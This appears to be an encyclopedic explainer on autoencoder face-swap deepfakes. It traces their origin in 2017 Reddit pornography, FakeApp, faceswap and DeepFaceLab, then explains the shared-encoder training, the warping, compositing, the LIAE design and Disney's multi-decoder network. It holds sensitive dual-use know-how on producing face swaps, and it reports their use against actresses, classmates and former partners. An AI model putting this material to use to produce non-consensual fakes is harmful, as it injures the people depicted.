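# Autoencoder face swapping and control over how much a face is altered

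## What is an autoencoder face swap, and how did it reach the public?

An autoencoder face swap is a photograph or video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's, while the head movements, expression and surroundings stay much the same. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an input into a short code and rebuild it from that code. The technique became famous in late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of well-known actresses. The user's name soon became the general word for such videos, and free programs using the same kind of network let people with no training in computer science make their own.

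A face swap can be partial, with the finished face anywhere between the original face in the footage and the inserted one. The degree of alteration is how far the finished face is from the original. Later designs let users choose this degree, which affects whether viewers recognise anyone in the result and whether software can flag it as a fake.

### Identity, attributes and codes

In her passport photo, a woman faces the camera in flat light with her mouth shut. In another photo, she is laughing on a beach at sunset, half turned away. Her identity is whatever lets a friend recognise her in both, such as the proportions of her face and the shape of her eyes. Her attributes are what changed between the two, such as pose, expression and lighting.

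An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its latent code, which is far shorter than the picture's list of pixel values. All possible codes together form the latent space. The decoder redraws the picture from its code. During training, the software compares the redrawn picture with the original and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Nobody decides in advance what each number should stand for. Mirsky and Lee explain in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) that the network's layers narrow towards the middle, which forces it to summarise. A passport photo and a photo of the same person laughing on a beach at sunset get different codes, because the decoder needs information about the laugh and the sunset to redraw the second photo.

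An identity embedding is also a list of numbers, but it comes from a face-recognition network trained to produce similar embeddings for pictures of the same person and different ones for pictures of different people. The woman's two photographs therefore have nearly the same embedding, while a stranger's passport photo has a very different one, even if the pose and lighting match hers exactly.

The original Reddit design learned the looks of two particular people from a large set of pictures of each, and took no identity embedding as input. In most current face swappers, according to *ID-Eraser* (2026), a network extracts an identity embedding, a compact representation of identity, from the new face and feeds it into the process that draws the result.

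### Swapping and reenactment

A face swap changes who appears in the footage but keeps what that person does. *TriDF* (2025) includes pose, illumination and expression among the things a swap preserves from the original. Reenactment keeps the person's identity and changes their expression, mouth, gaze or pose. Video Rewrite, a 1997 system that matched a filmed speaker's mouth to a different soundtrack, is an early example of reenactment by the usual definitions, since the speaker kept their own face. Gerardi, Walters and James (2020), in *Cyber-security implications of deepfakes*, count it as the first software recognisable as a deepfake tool.

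Mirsky and Lee describe a case in which a face swap has the same effect on viewers as a reenactment. Someone who wants a politician to appear to hold an opinion can film a look-alike and put the politician's face on the look-alike's body.

Two other categories are usually listed with these. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of the field, lists them as attribute editing, which alters general features of a face but not its identity or expression, and the synthesis of an entire face from random noise. The word "deepfake" now covers all four, as *Active Fake* (2024) notes, though it first meant only the face swap. All these definitions treat identity as something a method either transfers or leaves unchanged. They fit a partial swap badly, because the finished face does not fully have either person's identity.

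The source person is the person whose face goes into a video. The target video is the footage that receives the new face, and the target person is the person originally filmed in it. This usage is common in recent research, including *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026), where the source identity moves onto a target video. *Active Fake* reverses the terms, so the "target" identity replaces the "source" face. Gerardi and colleagues also implant the face of a "target" person, but they call the people in the original footage the "source" in one place and the "destination" in another.

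Reenactment papers add to the confusion. Mirsky and Lee use "source" for the person who supplies the movement in a reenactment, whereas *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* uses it for the face that gets animated. Anyone comparing results across papers should first check whose identity the finished face is supposed to have, because high similarity to "the source" is success under one convention and identity leakage (traces of the person whose face was replaced) under the other.

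### Before Reddit

People swapped faces by hand in photo editors long before neural networks could do it. Mirsky and Lee date the first more automated systems to between 2004 and 2008. A common academic approach used a 3D model of the face, a generic digital head with adjustable numbers for shape, pose and expression. Software adjusts the numbers until the head matches a photograph, and can then draw it at another angle. To swap two faces, a program fits the model to both people and renders the source person's features in the target person's pose.

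Little of this work reached ordinary users. Gerardi and colleagues list a dozen research systems for synthesising faces, published from 2008 onwards, and note that most had no publicly available version. The developers of faceswap, the open-source program that grew out of the Reddit code, complain in their project's introduction on GitHub that academics' code was "confusing and fragmentary" until one individual brought it together. They have an interest in telling the story this way, but it agrees with Gerardi and colleagues' more neutral account.

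### Reddit, FakeApp and the open projects

The Reddit forum for these videos opened on 2 November 2017, according to Timothy Anderson of Stanford University's Department of Electrical Engineering. The wider public heard of it on 11 December, when *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), an article on VICE's technology site Motherboard, reported on a pornographic video with the face of the actress Gal Gadot. On 25 January 2018, The Next Web (2018) reported that the forum had 15,000 members.

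By then a second program, FakeApp, had put the same kind of algorithm in an ordinary desktop application, so users no longer had to run scripts. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates its release to early January 2018, and a later account by the Motherboard reporter, VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, reports that it was available by the middle of that month. Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of 'Deepfake' celebrity porn videos* repeated a figure of more than 100,000 downloads without vouching for it.

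Mirsky and Lee attribute FakeApp to the user "deepfakes", but press reports from the time contradict them. The Next Web identifies its maker as a separate user, "deepfakeapp", with no connection to the original algorithm's creator. The Register, which also spoke to the maker, suggested that the two had collaborated. FakeApp's inner workings stayed private, and *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), a study of fakes found online, lists its method as unknown and records only a rumour that it copied the design of faceswap.

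Reddit closed the forum in early 2018, which Gerardi and colleagues credit with pushing deepfakes into the mainstream news. The closure did not affect the code, which was already on GitHub. Faceswap dates from 2017, and an early version of its GitHub introduction opens with a notice that the user "deepfakes" neither runs nor maintains the project. DeepFaceLab followed in June 2018 as a fork of faceswap, a copy that its owner then developed separately. Scientists used FaceSwap-GAN, another 2018 fork, to make DeepfakeTIMIT, a collection of fake videos for research. By 2019 users had largely left FakeApp for the open programs.

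### What a home user needed

The Reddit design trained on each person's pictures separately, learning to reconstruct each picture. This avoided the need for matched pairs, in which the source and target people have the same pose, expression and lighting. Matched pairs would be the most direct way to teach a network to swap faces, but almost none exist for any two people. The design used one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each. *ID-Eraser* describes the early systems as having a separate encoder for each person too, but *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* explicitly states that faceswap's two autoencoders share their encoder. Gerardi and colleagues trace the design loosely to UNIT, a 2017 research method for translating one kind of image into another without matched examples.

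The photographs therefore did not have to be matched, but there had to be many of them. Gaurav Oberoi, an engineer, tested the software on the television hosts Jimmy Fallon and John Oliver and reported the requirements in *Exploring DeepFakes* (2018). It needed between 300 and 2,000 pictures of each person. Training took 48 hours to give passable results and 72 to give fair ones, at a cost of about $36 on a rented graphics processor, a chip also used for video games. Converting one minute of video then took about 18 minutes. A home computer with a suitable graphics card could do the same work, and the software was free.

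The network had to be trained again for each new face. When Oberoi ran a third host, Jimmy Kimmel, through the network trained on Fallon and Oliver, the results were poor. The network also drew Oliver badly in profile, because few of the training pictures showed him from the side. Because of these limits, the easiest people to insert were those with many varied pictures online, above all celebrities. But in early 2018 Stylist, citing Motherboard, reported that people were using FakeApp on classmates and former partners.

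The quality of the results depended heavily on who made them. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) claim in *DeepFaceLab* that the program can reach cinema quality. That year, Gerardi and colleagues used DeepFaceLab and faceswap to put the face of Matt Lewis, technical director at the security company NCC Group, onto Daniel Craig in *Casino Royale*. They concluded that fakes made on consumer hardware were "not truly realistic", though an experienced and motivated user with a high-end graphics card could make something dangerous.

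The two verdicts are closer than they look. Petrov's co-authors include the visual-effects artist Chris Umé. According to its GitHub page, *DeepFaceLab* has no "make everything ok" button, and users should be skilled in professional video-editing software. The 2017 design let anyone with patience and a graphics card swap faces, but doing it well still took skill.

### Where the projects stand

Faceswap is still in development. Gitpedia's *deepfakes/faceswap*, a copy of the project's release notes, dates version 3.0.0 to 21 December 2025. Version 2.3.0, released two days earlier, was the last to run on TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks. Version 3 moved to PyTorch, a rival library. Morph's *Commit Graph*, a copy of the project's change log, runs to 28 March 2026 and includes an overhaul, made that month, of the stage that finds and cuts out faces. Every entry from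 late August 2023 onwards is credited to a single maintainer, "torzdf", so the future of the best-known open project may depend on one person.

DeepFaceLab is no longer being developed. According to its GitHub page, the owner archived the repository on 13 November 2024, but an older copy of a GitHub page for the project gives the date as 9 November 2023. Both dates are probably right. In July 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, already listed the repository as archived, with the last change to the code in October 2023. Another list, quoted in the same index, records a change in November 2024. GitHub accepts no changes to an archived repository, so the owner most likely reopened it in 2024, changed something and archived it again. The owner's GitHub profile also lists DeepFaceLive, a companion program that swaps faces during live video calls, as archived.

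Archiving ends the owner's updates, but the code stays public and existing copies keep working, which matters because many people had used the program. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) identified 16 methods in its sample of online deepfakes, and DeepFaceLab accounted for 74.8% of their use.

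## How does one encoder with two decoders learn to swap a face?

During training, the original Reddit network only learns to reproduce pictures of the two people. Afterwards, the program swaps faces by running a picture of one person through the decoder trained only on the other. Below, A is the source person and B is the target.

### One round of training

Training needs uniform pictures of faces, which a program cuts out of photographs and video frames. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe the usual steps in *Celeb-DF*, a paper that introduces a collection of fake celebrity videos. The program finds each face and marks its landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then turns, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions, and cuts out a square crop. After alignment, A's left eye is in nearly the same place in every crop.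 Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that good alignment improved every face-swapping method they tried, because the networks could work on the details of a face without also having to correct its position.

A round of training then goes like this:

1. The program takes one crop of A and distorts it slightly, as if someone had pulled at a photograph on a rubber sheet.
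2. The encoder turns the distorted crop into a code.
3. A's decoder draws a face from the code.
4. The program compares that face with the crop as it was before the distortion.
5. It changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, by a small amount in whichever direction would have reduced the difference.

The next round uses a crop of B and B's decoder, but the same encoder. *FakeTracer* (2023), a paper on exposing face swaps, describes this strict alternation. In *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects* (2020), a paper from Disney's research studio, Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues instead fed in pictures of everyone in random order. At every stage of training, they showed their network 100,000 pictures of each person, reusing the same few thousand crops many times.

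Two formulas, called losses, measure the difference in step 4:

L_A = |D_A(E(warp(x_A))) − x_A|

L_B = |D_B(E(warp(x_B))) − x_B|

Here x_A is a crop of A, warp is the random distortion, E is the encoder and D_A is A's decoder. The upright bars mean that the program subtracts the two pictures value by value, ignores minus signs and averages the results, so a perfect copy would have a loss of zero. If a pixel's red value is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the decoder draws 0.70, that value contributes an error of 0.10 to the average.

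Other versions follow the same logic but measure the difference between the two pictures in other ways. Petrov and colleagues combine two measures in DeepFaceLab. One compares the structure of the pictures, which helps the model learn the general look of a face faster, and the other squares the pixel errors, which gives a clearer result.

The encoder E appears in both formulas, so every round adjusts it. A's decoder, D_A, appears only in the first, so B's face never directly changes it. The tutorial *swap face*, whose writer heard from the original program's developers, describes this asymmetry and the distortion as the two clever parts of the design.

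Once training has finished, the swap is a single expression:

D_A(E(x_B))

The encoder converts a frame of B into a code, and A's decoder generates an image from that code. If this works, the image shows A's face with B's expression, angle and lighting.

Neither loss contains this expression. To score a swap directly, the program would need a matched pair, and those almost never exist. Naruniec and colleagues state that their training enforces nothing about swapped faces. The quality of the swap is therefore a by-product of learning to copy faces.

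### The layers and their sizes

Faceswap (2025) still includes the original model, now as a template for developers writing their own. The model works on crops of 64 × 64 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one crop is 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers.

Most of the layers are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters across the picture and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. The responses of one filter form a grid called a map, and 8 × 8 × 512 stands for 512 maps of eight by eight. The crop goes through these stages:

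| Stage | Shape | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 |
| Encoder, layer 1 | 32 × 32 × 128 | 131,072 |
| Encoder, layer 2 | 16 × 16 × 256 | 65,536 |
| Encoder, layer 3 | 8 × 8 × 512 | 32,768 |
| Encoder, layer 4 | 4 × 4 × 1,024 | 16,384 |
| Code | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Encoder, first expansion | 4 × 4 × 1,024 | 16,384 |
| Encoder, output | 8 × 8 × 512 | 32,768 |
| Decoder, layer 1 | 16 × 16 × 256 | 65,536 |
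| Decoder, layer 2 | 32 × 32 × 128 | 131,072 |
| Decoder, layer 3 | 64 × 64 × 64 | 262,144 |
| Rebuilt face | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 |

The encoder's early layers hold far more numbers than the face crop. Only the code is smaller than the crop, with one-twelfth as many numbers. The two expansion steps after the code are still part of the shared encoder, and Dolhansky and colleagues note the same arrangement in the versions they used.

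*swap face* calls the 8 × 8 × 512 block the smaller representation of the picture, although it has 32,768 numbers, almost three times as many as the crop. But the network computes all of them from the 1,024 numbers in the code, so the block cannot hold anything about the picture that is missing from the code.

Each expanding layer makes the maps larger again by producing four times as many as it needs and rearranging them, so that one value from each of four maps goes into a two-by-two patch in a single map. The last layer turns 64 maps into the three colour values of each pixel.

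The GitHub user h4rk8s posted an early variant of the script that gives the size of every filter. Those sizes imply that the encoder has about 70 million weights and each decoder about 6 million. The two decoders have the same structure, and the model uses the same encoder to reconstruct a face as to swap it, so only the decoder's 6 million weights determine whether the output looks like A or B.

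### What the narrow middle throws away

A code of 1,024 numbers cannot reproduce 12,288 pixel values exactly, so training favours the information that reduces the error most. Turning the head or moving a lamp changes thousands of pixel values, while an eyelash changes only a few. The code therefore comes to hold the head's angle and the direction of the light, but not details such as individual eyelashes.

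The code can also leave out anything that never changes. A's eyes are the same colour in every crop that reaches A's decoder, so the decoder can store that colour in its weights. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on detecting these videos, gives the intuition that the encoder keeps general information about lighting, position and expression, and each decoder supplies the constant shapes and details of one person's face.

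This method blurs the swapped face. Afchar and colleagues note that autoencoders rebuild fine detail poorly because the encoding space is limited, and Petrov and colleagues find that nearly all swapping methods of the time produce faces that are too smooth, without moles or wrinkles.

According to Afchar and colleagues, widening the code improves fine details but does not work properly, because the face starts to resemble the one that went in, which in a swap is B's. The wider code carries the shape of B's features through to A's decoder, which draws them. A narrow code means the network does not have to store whole pictures. It also removes much of B's identity, and that removal makes a swap possible.

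### Why the two people must share an encoder

Suppose two autoencoders train separately, one on A and one on B. Each learns to reconstruct its own person's face, but A's decoder cannot use B's codes, because the numbers in a code have no preset meaning and come to represent different things in each network. One number might represent how far the mouth is open in A's network and the direction of the light in B's. Given B's code, A's decoder would then open or close A's mouth depending on the direction of the light on B's face.

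Zucconi's widely cited tutorial, *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes*, similarly explains that separately trained networks learn different features, so they are incompatible. Sharing the encoder removes the problem because one set of weights has to describe both people. Faces have similar structure, so the most efficient encoding uses the same numbers for A's open mouth and B's open mouth.

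*Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) describes the encoder as extracting expression and pose, which vary, and each decoder as combining them with the unchanging features of its own person. Each decoder trains on crops of only one person, so identity never varies within its set. Because the encoder's code is narrow, identity tends to be stored in the decoder instead of the code.

The method also works on subjects other than faces. Zucconi made 3D renderings of an apple and a kiwi fruit from different angles, trained the network on them and turned apples into kiwis. The two subjects should be similar, though, and Zucconi thinks it unlikely that the method could turn a face into a fruit. Similarity helps even between faces. When Dolhansky and colleagues made their collection of fake videos, they paired people who looked alike because this tended to give better results with the autoencoder.

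### What the random distortion adds

The program makes two kinds of random change to each crop, for different purposes. *OGAN* (2020), a paper on disrupting face swaps, lists rotations, shifts, magnifications and very small changes of colour. These give the network more variety than the photographs contain. In h4rk8s's variant, the picture the network must copy turns and shifts along with the input, so these changes do not change the copying task.

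The warp applies only to the input. That script lays a grid of 25 points over the face, moves each point a small random distance, and stretches the picture to follow, so one nostril may end up a little too wide or an eye a little too low. The target comes from the same photograph, unwarped. The network therefore cannot score well by copying the shapes it receives, and has to draw A's nose at its real width even though the input shows it wrong.

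B's face, aligned in the same way, is much like a distorted picture of A, with, say, the eyes a little too close together and the jaw too broad. A's decoder was trained to correct such errors, so it corrects these too and produces A's face. *swap face* reports this explanation from the original developers, who add that without warped training pictures the network might not be able to treat B's face in this way. Mirsky and Lee similarly say that the warps in DeepFaceLab help fit an identity to arbitrary face shapes. Naruniec and colleagues compare a version of the method that uses such warps to a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore a clean picture from a corrupted one.

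The explanation is good but probably incomplete. Naruniec and colleagues trained their network with only random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and no local stretching, yet it swapped faces convincingly at over a million pixels. The shared encoder and the narrow code can evidently achieve a good deal without the warp. A small stretch also imitates only differences of shape, not a beard or a different skin colour, which may be another reason why people who look alike make better pairs.

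### Why the separation is never clean

Both losses could fall very low with identity still in the code. For example, the encoder could use one of its 1,024 numbers to record whose face is in the crop, with 0 for A and 1 for B, without making either loss worse. A's decoder would then receive only 0s for that number during training, but a 1 at the swap. No training example covers that case, so the output could be A, B, a mixture or a smear.

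The narrow code discourages such waste and the warp makes the decoders tolerant of odd inputs, but neither rules it out. *FakeTracer* states that the encoder can remove identity and keep the rest, but *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* calls the split a heuristic idea, and Afchar and colleagues write only that the design may separate the two kinds of information. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the separation can fail in both directions.

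The target person's identity can carry over into the finished face, as happens when the code is too wide. The decoder can also learn to reproduce something that should instead follow the footage. Naruniec and colleagues filmed one volunteer twice, indoors under controlled lighting and outdoors in sunlight, and trained a separate decoder on each recording. Given the same target footage, the two decoders drew the eyes open to different degrees, because the volunteer had squinted in the sun. The squint was the same in most of the outdoor pictures, so the network learned it as if it were part of his face.

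Petrov and colleagues report that the two-decoder design does not keep enough information from the target, such as its lighting, so DeepFaceLab also offers a design called LIAE.

Recent work suggests that other kinds of network also have difficulty separating identity from attributes. The original model, from a 2017 program, has no loss term that penalises mixing them. *TraceDiffusion* (2026), on sharing private images, tested such penalties on an identity encoder, using pictures of 10,177 people labelled for 40 attributes. Penalties strong enough to keep the attributes out tended to destroy the identity signal, and weaker ones let the attributes leak in. The paper calls the problem "a fundamental challenge". *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), on replacing faces to protect privacy, assumes in its mathematical analysis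 that some overlap always remains, and describes perfect separation as "unattainable in practice".

### Pictures, computing time and labour

A's decoder can draw only what it has learned from A's pictures. If A never blinks in them, the decoder has little information about how to draw A's closed eyes when B blinks. Naruniec and colleagues found that networks trained on just two people were worse at closed eyes and stuck-out tongues when the source person's footage contained neither. Early fakes were known for not blinking. Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, attribute this to the photographs people post online, which seldom show anyone with closed eyes.

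Pictures of the target person, B, are easier to get because they come from the footage itself, which contains exactly the expressions and lighting that the swap will need. Someone has to collect the pictures of the source person.

Estimates differ on how many images training requires. Mirsky and Lee give 2,000 to 5,000 portraits of each person for the main open programs, while Oberoi reported 300 to 2,000 from a hands-on test in 2018. Dolhansky and colleagues trained on a sample of 5,000 face frames. But the count is a poor guide by itself, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. In the Disney project, a single recording of two to four minutes contained 3,000 to 6,000 frames, and the network still had trouble with poses the recordings did not cover.

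Each new pair also needs its own training, since a third person has no decoder. Dolhansky and colleagues at Facebook had 857 people in their first training group, enough to form more than 360,000 pairs. At one day per pair on one graphics processor, training them all would have taken almost 1,000 years. They trained 6,683 pairs instead, which took 18 years of processor time spread over more than 800 processors.

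One day is roughly the middle of the published range for a single pair. In 2018 Li and Lyu put the training time at about 72 hours on one graphics processor, and Afchar and colleagues reported several days on conventional processors. *OGAN* also gives several days, on high-end hardware. Petrov and colleagues limited training to an average of three hours for a comparison in which DeepFaceLab produced faces of only 96 by 96 pixels. Dolhansky and colleagues trained for a day to produce faces 128 or 256 pixels across. Naruniec and colleagues needed about three days for two people at 1,024 by 1,024, on the same model of graphics card that Petrov and colleagues used. These programs differ and were trained to different stopping standards, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but small faces clearly take much less training time than large ones.

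Computing is also only part of the work. In *I created my own deepfake*, the Ars Technica reporter Timothy Lee (2019) spent two weeks and $552 putting the face of the *Star Trek* android Data onto Mark Zuckerberg in footage of his testimony to Congress. Lee began by collecting hours of video, and the result was still imperfect, according to the Daily Dot (2019). Petrov's co-author Chris Umé made a well-known, professional series of fake Tom Cruise clips using DeepFaceLab, ordinary video-editing tools and an actor who impersonates Cruise. Each clip took weeks, according to an interview with Umé cited in FlowingData's *deeptomcruise breakdown* (2021).

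Other techniques have since greatly reduced these requirements. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study of models that people share online, reports that adapting a general image generator to one person can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes. The comparison is loose, because such a model draws new pictures of the person instead of replacing a face in existing footage. Still, it shows that the need for hundreds or thousands of pictures comes from this design, in which a decoder has to learn one face from scratch.

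### Back into the frame

The network outputs a small, upright, square picture of a face. Turning it into a video takes several more steps, and each can leave its own visible fault. Some problems start earlier, when the program looks for faces in the footage. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) built a large test collection of manipulated videos and found that the methods they tried failed or left strong artefacts unless the target's face was nearly front-facing. The program can also miss a face when something covers it, and Afchar and colleagues describe videos in which some frames keep the original face.

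The program first undoes the alignment. It recorded how it turned, scaled and shifted each face to make the crop, so it can reverse the transformation and put the new face where the old one was. If the face in the frame is 320 pixels wide and the network's output is 64, each generated pixel has to cover a five-by-five patch. This adds to the blur from the narrow code, and the face looks softer than the hair and collar around it. Li and Lyu built their detector on this mismatch.

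Errors in the landmarks make the swapped face tremble in video. Naruniec and colleagues explain that most landmark detectors are designed for accuracy on single images, not consistency between frames. The landmarks shift slightly from one frame to the next, which shifts the crop and changes the output. Naruniec and colleagues noticed the trembling particularly at 512 by 512 pixels and above, so generating larger faces removes one fault but exposes this one. Li and colleagues list the same flickering among the common defects of older deepfake datasets.

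The next step uses a mask, the outline that separates the new face from the part of the frame that stays. Li and colleagues found two kinds in earlier collections. Some masks were rectangles, which may not cover the whole original face. Others followed the landmarks from the eyebrows down to the lower lip and left a visible edge. Dolhansky and colleagues note that when a mask stops at the brow, B's eyebrows can remain just above A's, giving the finished face "double eyebrows".

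According to *swap face*, the original program had no mask of its own. Later versions of the decoder can draw one along with the face, as *OGAN* describes and Faceswap's current code optionally allows. Objects in front of the face remain difficult. In the Disney tests, a hand passing before the face sometimes blended into it and looked transparent, and the method could not handle people with glasses. Dolhansky and colleagues also found their autoencoder swaps weak on glasses and extreme poses, but they rated these swaps above the other methods they tried and found them steady from frame to frame.

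The mask also limits how much of a person the swap can replace. Naruniec and colleagues note that their method and the others they examined keep the original shape of the head. A successful swap puts A's eyes, nose and mouth on B's head and keeps B's hair, ears and outline.

The next step is colour matching, because A's pictures and B's footage come from different cameras and rooms. Without it, the new face can look like a patch of another skin tone, a fault that Li and colleagues illustrate. DeepFaceLab offers several methods. A simple one, which Naruniec and colleagues describe in one of DeepFaceLab's models, shifts the colours of the new face until their average and spread match those of the original. A single adjustment for the whole face cannot reproduce light that falls on only one cheek, so this step works best when the network has already picked up the lighting from the footage, which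 Petrov and colleagues admit the two-decoder design often fails to do.

The last step is blending, usually Poisson blending, which copies the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of their values. The program sets the colours at the edge of the mask to those of the frame, then calculates the colours inside so that the new face keeps its pattern of light and dark. This hides the join if the two faces have similar light at the edge. Otherwise, the correction spreads inwards over the whole face. Naruniec and colleagues show faces that look bleached as a result, and found visible seams in output from both faceswap and DeepFaceLab where the boundaries did not match.

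Blending can change who the finished face looks like. When Dolhansky and colleagues applied Poisson blending to the whole mask, it often mixed the two identities into an "average" face that no longer looked like the source person, so they kept it to a narrow band along the edge. Naruniec and colleagues saw a similar effect with a method that splits a picture into layers, from coarse light and shade to fine detail. With the same network, taking the two coarsest layers from B's frame gave A's face in B's light, while taking the four coarsest gave a mixture of the original frame and the network's output.

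## How did later face swappers change the design?

The original design stores a person's identity in the weights of that person's decoder, so every new face needs a new decoder and more training. Later designs store identity elsewhere. DeepFaceLab's LIAE structure puts it in one half of the code. One-photo swappers train once on many people and extract identity from a picture for each swap, so a user needs one picture instead of hundreds or thousands. Where a design stores identity also affects how much of the target person remains visible in the finished face.

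### DeepFaceLab's DF and LIAE

DF is close to the original design, with one encoder and one middle block, called Inter, shared by both people, and a separate decoder for each. A's decoder is trained only to reconstruct pictures of A, which helps explain why DF reproduces too little of the lighting in B's footage.

LIAE has one encoder, one decoder and two middle blocks. InterAB receives crops of both people, while InterB receives only crops of B, the target person. The decoder's input is two codes joined end to end, which the double bar marks here:

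| What the decoder draws | Code it receives |
|---|---|
| Source person A, in training | InterAB(E(x_A)) ‖ InterAB(E(x_A)) |
| Target person B, in training | InterAB(E(x_B)) ‖ InterB(E(x_B)) |
| The swap | InterAB(E(x_B)) ‖ InterAB(E(x_B)) |

Petrov and colleagues describe the two codes that the decoder receives in training. The first half of each code always comes from InterAB. The second half comes from InterAB when the target is a picture of A and from InterB when it is a picture of B, so the decoder learns to draw A whenever the second half comes from InterAB. *Introducing Explicit Gaze Constraints to Face Swapping* (Wilson, Shic and Jain, 2023) adds the code for the swap. The program takes a frame of B and puts InterAB's output in both halves, and the decoder draws A with B's expression and pose. Wilson and colleagues offer the intuition that the first half represents attributes and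 the second represents identity.

Some part of the network has to belong to one person only. According to the Faceswap project forum, a model made entirely of shared parts would recreate both faces well but never swap them. LIAE, according to the same forum, came from an earlier model with three middle blocks, one for each person and one shared by both. LIAE merges A's block with the shared one, which saves graphics memory but produces a model that swaps well in one direction only. Putting B's face on A would require B's block, InterB, to process a picture of A, and InterB never receives one in training.

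LIAE probably keeps lighting better because of its single decoder. The decoder has learned to redraw B's own frames, so it has already drawn faces in the light that the swap must match. Petrov and colleagues designed LIAE to keep the lighting consistent, and in their example pictures it also follows the shape of B's face more closely than DF does. They consider this an improvement because the new face fits B's head. But a face with B's outline looks less like A, and later researchers treat a jawline inherited from B as identity leakage.

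The original network can leave traces of identity in the code, and its training does not penalize this. DeepFaceLab has an optional training mode, TrueFace, that addresses the problem by pulling the codes for the two people closer together.

### How the two structures scored

Petrov and colleagues compared DeepFaceLab with earlier methods on the first 500 videos of FaceForensics++, taking 100 evenly spaced frames from each. They limited its training to about three hours on average. Pose error is the distance between the head angles in the original frame and in the swap. Landmark error, their measure of expression, is the distance between the facial landmarks in the two images.

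Their third measure is structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares two pictures x and y window by window:

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is the variance of its pixel values, and σ_xy is the covariance, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places in both pictures. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1. Two windows with the same average brightness but unrelated patterns score close to 0.

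| Method | SSIM (higher is better) | Landmark error (lower is better) | Pose error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.71 | 1.15 | 4.75 |
| DF | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| LIAE | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The fall in pose error from 4.75 to about 1 is large, but it is a weak basis for ranking the designs. The paper tests its own system against ready-made swaps from FaceForensics++, which it describes as inadequately trained, so some of the gap may come from training rather than design. The DF model was also a light version that produces only small faces. The difference in pose error between DF and LIAE is small compared with the spread, which is 1.07 for DF and 0.86 for LIAE. An older method based on 3D face models had the lowest landmark error, 0.35, but the worst pose error, 6.01.

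On all three measures, a result scores better the closer it stays to the original frame. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* points out that a program that returned the target's face unchanged would have almost no pose or expression error, even though it had swapped nothing. LIAE's higher scores may therefore partly reflect how much of B it keeps.

Petrov and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which adds a second network that learns to tell generated faces from real photographs while the first learns to produce faces that pass as real. The GAN brought out wrinkles and moles, but it raised the pose error of a larger version of DF from 1.06 to 1.33. Adding TrueFace as well lowered the error to 0.99.

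Small features can be wrong even when the whole face scores well. Wilson and colleagues note that the eyes take up about 5.6% of the face but attract about 40% of viewers' attention. They trained LIAE on 12 pairs of people and found that the eyes in the swaps pointed about 6 degrees away from the original gaze on average. Giving more weight to errors around the eyes, through either DeepFaceLab's own option or a separate gaze-measuring network, reduced this difference by about a fifth. The tool they used to measure gaze has an error of around 4 degrees.

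Their training schedule also reduces the work per person, because the network can learn most of what it needs about faces from photographs of other people. Each model first trained for 100,000 rounds on a public collection of celebrity photographs, and only the last 20,000 rounds used photographs of the two people in the swap.

### Disney's network with many decoders

Naruniec and colleagues at Disney built a network with one encoder and a decoder for each identity, which they call a comb, with the decoders as its teeth. They trained it on recordings of six volunteers, two of them filmed in two kinds of light with a decoder for each, which made eight decoders. Any recording can supply the face for any other. Covering the same pairs with two-decoder networks would take 28 models.

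The second change is that training starts on tiny pictures, smaller than 16 by 16 pixels, and adds layers to the network as the pictures grow, up to 1024 by 1024. The smallest pictures show little more than the pose and the broad layout of the face, so the network has to get these right before it works on skin and eyelashes. When Naruniec and colleagues trained the full-size network from the start, it drew reasonable faces but lost the target's pose and expression, and after 80,000 rounds it failed completely. On a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, the largest faces they could get were 256 by 256 pixels from DeepFaceLab and 128 by 128 from faceswap.

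The loss ignores everything outside the face. For each crop, the program outlines the landmarks, enlarges the outline by 10% so that it does not lose the eyebrows, and makes a mask m with the value 1 inside and 0 outside. Training then compares only the masked pictures:

L = Σ_p average over x_p of f(m · x_p, m · D_p(E(x_p)))

The sum runs over the people p, each with a decoder D_p. The comparison f is SSIM for the smallest pictures and a version of SSIM computed at several scales for larger ones. Hair and background contribute nothing to the sum, so the network uses no capacity on them.

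The eight-decoder network was also better than two-decoder ones at expressions missing from the source person's footage, such as closed eyes. Naruniec and colleagues attribute this to a richer general representation of faces. An encoder that has seen several people close their eyes can represent closed eyes in a way that depends less on any one face, which should make the code easier for A's decoder to use. They gave each model the same number of training rounds, so extra rounds do not explain the gain. However, they show the improvement only in example pictures, without scores. Training time grows roughly in line with the amount of footage, but they suggest that including the extra people may be worthwhile even for a single swap if the source footage is limited.

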